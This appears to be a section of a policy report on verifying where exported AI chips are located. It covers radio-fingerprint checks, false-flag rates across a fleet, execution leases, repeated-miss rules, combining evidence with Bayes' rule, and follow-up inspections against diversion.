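Testing a check against randomly placed radios can be misleading, as the five-frequency channel test shows. Once its threshold is wide enough to tolerate a new rack, the test still rejects radios in unrelated positions but accepts fairly crude forgeries. An evaluator who tried a thousand randomly placed radios might therefore report nearly perfect detection. That result would show how much channel measurements differ between ordinary places, not how well the test detects a forger who is deliberately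 aiming for measurements it accepts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication*, propose a stricter measure called stable hitting. Under this measure, a forger succeeds only by landing inside the acceptance region repeatedly and at will, across different packets, times, channels and receiver states. They argue that one good imitation in a laboratory is not enough, because errors in estimating the target, generating the signal and compensating for the channel can amplify one another.

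Stable hitting is a reasonable standard for an operator who must pass every day. It is too generous to a check that allows unlimited retries, where one lucky hit is enough. The attack team should therefore face the exact pass rule that the verifier will use. Zhang and colleagues also want any claim that a fingerprint is unforgeable to name the attacker it applies to. The three adversary classes that IAPS described offer a way to do that, and an evaluator might equip the team for each class as follows:

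| Adversary class | What the team gets | Attacks it should at least try |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Ordinary tools and a few days on site | Leaving the radio behind, changing its power, moving an antenna |
| Covertly adversarial | Months in the hall, identical servers, software-defined radios, a reconfigurable surface and leased fibre | Relays, forged channels and gradual changes to the enrolment, all without raising an alarm |
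| Openly adversarial | The same, plus a specialist laboratory and no need for secrecy | Extracting the key, jamming, moving the anchors |

An average over all attacks would hide the result that matters most, because an operator will choose the attack that works. Against the best defence Reising and colleagues tested, for example, the few attacks that succeeded all imitated the same adapter. If the team finds no successful attack, it can report only that the check withstood the attacks it tried with the resources available to the team.

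### What the error rates mean for a fleet

As an illustration, suppose a verifier checks 100,000 chips once, and operators have diverted 1% of them. The check detects 90% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. In the second column, forgery has cut detection to 10%.

| | 90% detection | 10% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips flagged | 900 | 100 |
| Honest chips flagged | 99 | 99 |
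| Share of flags that are correct | 90% | 50% |
| Diverted chips that pass | 100 | 900 |

At 90% detection, an investigator who follows up a flag will usually find that the chip is missing. At 10% detection, half the visits are wasted, and the chips the check catches probably belong to careless smugglers. The number of flags also falls from 999 to 199, which an official could easily mistake for a fall in smuggling.

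A pass is also weaker evidence when the detection rate is lower. With 90% detection, about 0.1% of the chips that pass are somewhere else. With 10% detection, the share is 0.9%, barely below the 1% the verifier would have assumed without a check.

The 99 false flags also recur with every round of checks, so daily checks would produce about 36,000 a year unless the verifier waits for repeated failures. Error rates that seem acceptable in research can be far too high at this scale. *SoK* (2025), a review of systems that recognise people from Wi-Fi CSI, sets a maximum of 5% for the equal error rate, the point at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. A chip check that wrongly failed 5% of honest chips would flag 4,950 of them each time.

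### Leases and repeated misses

In 5G CATS, the timing scheme with a mobile radio inside the GPU package, an honest reply misses the time limit about once in a thousand rounds. An earlier design, PowerCATS, erased the chip's key after a failed check. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied that rule to their simulated rounds, it permanently disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 rounds.

Execution leases replaced erasure. Each time a chip passes the location check, the verifier sends it a signed lease with an expiry time. The chip computes only while it holds a valid lease, so if the lease expires, it can resume after its next pass. With one lease per round, no honest chip in the replay stopped for more than one round.

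Even that could be too much for a large training run in which every chip waits for the others. If 10,000 chips each miss one round in a thousand, independently, about ten are idle each round, and all of them pass only once in about 22,000 rounds. A lease that allows two missed rounds would nearly eliminate the problem, because an honest chip would have to miss three in a row to be idled. But the longer lease would also help a dishonest operator. The simulated verifier rejected 27% of replies relayed over 150 kilometres, and a chip whose replies were relayed that far would be idle only about 2% of the time under the longer lease, if its misses were independent.

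Leases therefore need a second rule that counts misses. Rajaraman and colleagues flag a chip that misses 9 or more of its last 1,000 rounds. If every honest round has a probability of 0.001 of missing, independently of the others, the probability of a false flag in one window is

$$P(X\ge 9)=\sum_{k=9}^{1000}\binom{1000}{k}(0.001)^k(0.999)^{1000-k}\approx 1.1\times10^{-6}$$

An honest chip misses one round per window on average, so nine misses would be very unusual. But the verifier rechecks the window after every round, which creates more chances for a false flag. By a rough calculation, this makes false flags about eight times as frequent as they would be with separate windows. A fleet of 100,000 chips would still produce less than one false flag for every 1,000 rounds.

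The assumption that misses are independent matters far more. Suppose the average miss rate stays at one in a thousand, but misses come in runs of ten because the network is briefly congested. A chip then has one run in every 10,000 rounds on average, so about one window in ten contains a run. The false-flag probability rises from about one in a million to about one in ten. Congestion would probably also affect every chip on the same base station at once.

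Rajaraman and colleagues saw no clustering of missed rounds, and none of their 20 honest chips missed more than four. But the simulated cells carried no other traffic, and the researchers had set the thresholds using the same rounds. They acknowledge that 20 runs can't validate the false-alarm rate. An evaluator should look for runs of misses in the months of honest recordings, and could investigate a burst that affects a whole cell as one event.

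The rule worked well against relays in the replay. It flagged 14 of 20 chips at 50 kilometres and all 20 at 100 kilometres, where it took a median of 374 rounds. At 300 kilometres it needed at most nine rounds. The rule would therefore probably expose a relay between Gdansk and Kaliningrad, which most individual checks would miss. Running 374 rounds takes about six hours at one round a minute, or 16 days at one an hour.

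An operator that knows the rule can count its own misses by watching for leases that don't arrive. After the eighth miss, it could switch the chip off until the oldest misses drop out of the window. To prevent this, the window should advance only when the verifier sends a challenge, and an unanswered challenge should count as a miss unless the operator announced the downtime beforehand.

### Combining measurements

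A verifier can combine several results with Bayes' rule. Let $D$ mean that the chip has been diverted and $H$ that it is where it should be. After two results $e_1$ and $e_2$, the odds of diversion are

$$\frac{P(D\mid e_1,e_2)}{P(H\mid e_1,e_2)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(H)}\cdot\frac{P(e_1\mid D)}{P(e_1\mid H)}\cdot\frac{P(e_2\mid D,e_1)}{P(e_2\mid H,e_1)}$$

The last two fractions are likelihood ratios. In the fleet example with 90% detection, a flag has a ratio of 0.9/0.001, or 900, which turns odds of diversion of 1 to 99 into 900 to 99. A pass has a ratio of about 0.1, so passing two independent checks of this quality divides the odds by about 100.

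The signal-strength and channel-fingerprint checks are not independent if one trick defeats both. A relay antenna can do this because, placed in the chip's old position, it produces both the right signal strength and the right channel fingerprint. Suppose 90% of the diverted chips that pass the signal-strength check also pass the fingerprint check. The likelihood ratio of the second pass is then about 0.9, so the verifier learns almost nothing from it. If the operator leaves the original radio behind, the emitter fingerprint will match too.

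Honest failures can also have a common cause. A new rack may change both the signal strength and the channel. A verifier who multiplied two ratios of 900, as if the failures were independent, would then be almost certain of wrongdoing when the only change was the rack.

An additional measurement is most useful when the operator has to solve a different problem to spoof it. Timing complements a channel fingerprint well, because the relay that reproduces the fingerprint also delays the reply. To find out how much each measurement adds, evaluators have to test the attack team against all of them together. Multiplying pass rates from separate tests would assume that the measurements are independent, which is what the evaluators are trying to check.

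### Following up a failed check

A failed radio check is a reason to investigate further, and the follow-up should not depend on radio. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald rated several options that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, or accredited auditors could use within about a year. "High" means that a method is difficult to evade even for well-resourced, state-linked buyers. "Medium" means that a sophisticated operator has ways around it. The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not test results. The triggers in the last column are suggestions for a radio check.

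| Option | Effectiveness | Access needed | When a failed radio check should trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | A chip or rack keeps failing and the operator gives an ordinary explanation |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | The repeated-miss test flags a chip, or the replies look genuine but may be relayed |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Many chips fail without a common fault, a requested chip doesn't arrive, or the operator refuses the other options |

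Avellar and Grunewald didn't rate radio checks. By their definitions, a check without anchors would probably rate low, because an operator with moderate resources can imitate the outside signals alone. A check with fixed anchors might reach medium if its design binds the radio to the GPU.

In a directed walkthrough, the operator's staff carry a camera through the hall while an auditor tells them where to go, which racks to open and which serial numbers to show. The auditor can also ask them to hold up a code, which makes recorded or AI-generated video harder to use. A walkthrough can quickly confirm that a new cabinet stands beside the antenna, but it is weaker evidence that the servers contain the right chips.

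A return request gives the operator 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip, identified by serial number, to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Relaying a signal can't defeat this check because the chip itself has to arrive, and the method also works for chips that are switched off in a warehouse. Forty-eight hours may still be long enough to fly a diverted chip back from a neighbouring country. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier, which makes it harder to hide where the parcel came from. Requesting several chips at once would also help. If an operator with a large stock has diverted half of it, five random requests have a 97% chance of including a missing chip. If it has diverted a tenth, 29 requests are needed for a 95% chance.

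The method places little burden on honest operators if the verifier uses it sparingly. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which the operator replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 already has about 450 replacements a year. Requesting every chip behind the 36,000 false flags from daily checks would be infeasible. If the servers have tamper seals, the verifier would also have to authorise each opening and enrol the server again.

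Operators can also deceive inspectors who examine the hardware directly. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers set out thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and reused some for a Commerce Department inspection (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2026). One defendant has pleaded guilty and another denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that the equipment works, and suggest attestation from a powered-on chip as stronger confirmation than a serial number.

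Inspections also share a weakness with radio checks, because both cover only the places where the operator has said the chips are. Avellar and Grunewald note that early nuclear safeguards relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency then began to use a wider range of information about each country.

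### Silence and jamming

A chip may stop responding because of a power cut, a repair or a broken antenna, or because its operator would rather miss a check than fail it. If missing a check has no consequences, a dishonest operator will do so. A verifier could allow a fixed amount of announced downtime, ask for a video walkthrough once that is used up, and ask for the chip itself if the explanation is unconvincing.

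Some compliant owners keep their chips on isolated networks, where the chips can't answer remote checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, says the bill allows periodic on-site audits at such sites. An operator should have to declare that a site is isolated before installing chips there. Otherwise, it could claim this only once the chips start failing location checks.

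Jamming leaves a trace that an ordinary fault doesn't. An anchor inside the hall would probably measure a strong rise in noise across the band while replies from many chips disappear at once. This shows that someone is interfering, though not who. According to AI Frontiers, deliberately slowing replies to a timing check would also raise suspicion, because it would give an unusually broad range of possible locations.

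Execution leases remove the advantage of keeping challenges from reaching a chip, because a chip that receives none stops computing. They also let an outsider with a jammer shut down an honest operator's data centre. A longer lease would keep chips running through short attacks and outages, but would let a diverted chip run for longer after the last check it passed.

Such a lock goes beyond what the Chip Security Act requires. The same campaign group claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring one. Under that wording, a manufacturer could still add a lock voluntarily. Without a lock, the verifier depends on people to act on a report.

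### Costs to honest operators

The bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. One late reply is surely not credible evidence, but nine late replies in a thousand might be. Exporters and BIS should agree on a threshold before the checks begin. Otherwise, cautious exporters may report every fault and trigger investigations of honest customers. Operators also need a way to contest a flag and access to the measurements behind it.

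Keeping those measurements creates a privacy problem. The systems that *SoK* reviews identify people from the way their bodies alter Wi-Fi CSI, so anchors that record CSI in a data hall could also collect information about the technicians there. The anchor could compare each measurement with the enrolment internally and send only the score, but if it deleted the measurement, nobody could re-examine a disputed failure. A compromise would be to keep encrypted recordings for a few weeks and decrypt them only when an operator appeals or an investigation begins.

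Foreign customers may object to the checks even if the radios work perfectly. An opinion article in Dataquest, *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, argues that mandatory tracking would make American technology look like an extension of the American government. A verifier could answer part of that objection by publishing what the anchors record and letting the operator's own experts inspect the anchors, but inspecting them closely would also help the operator learn how to spoof them.
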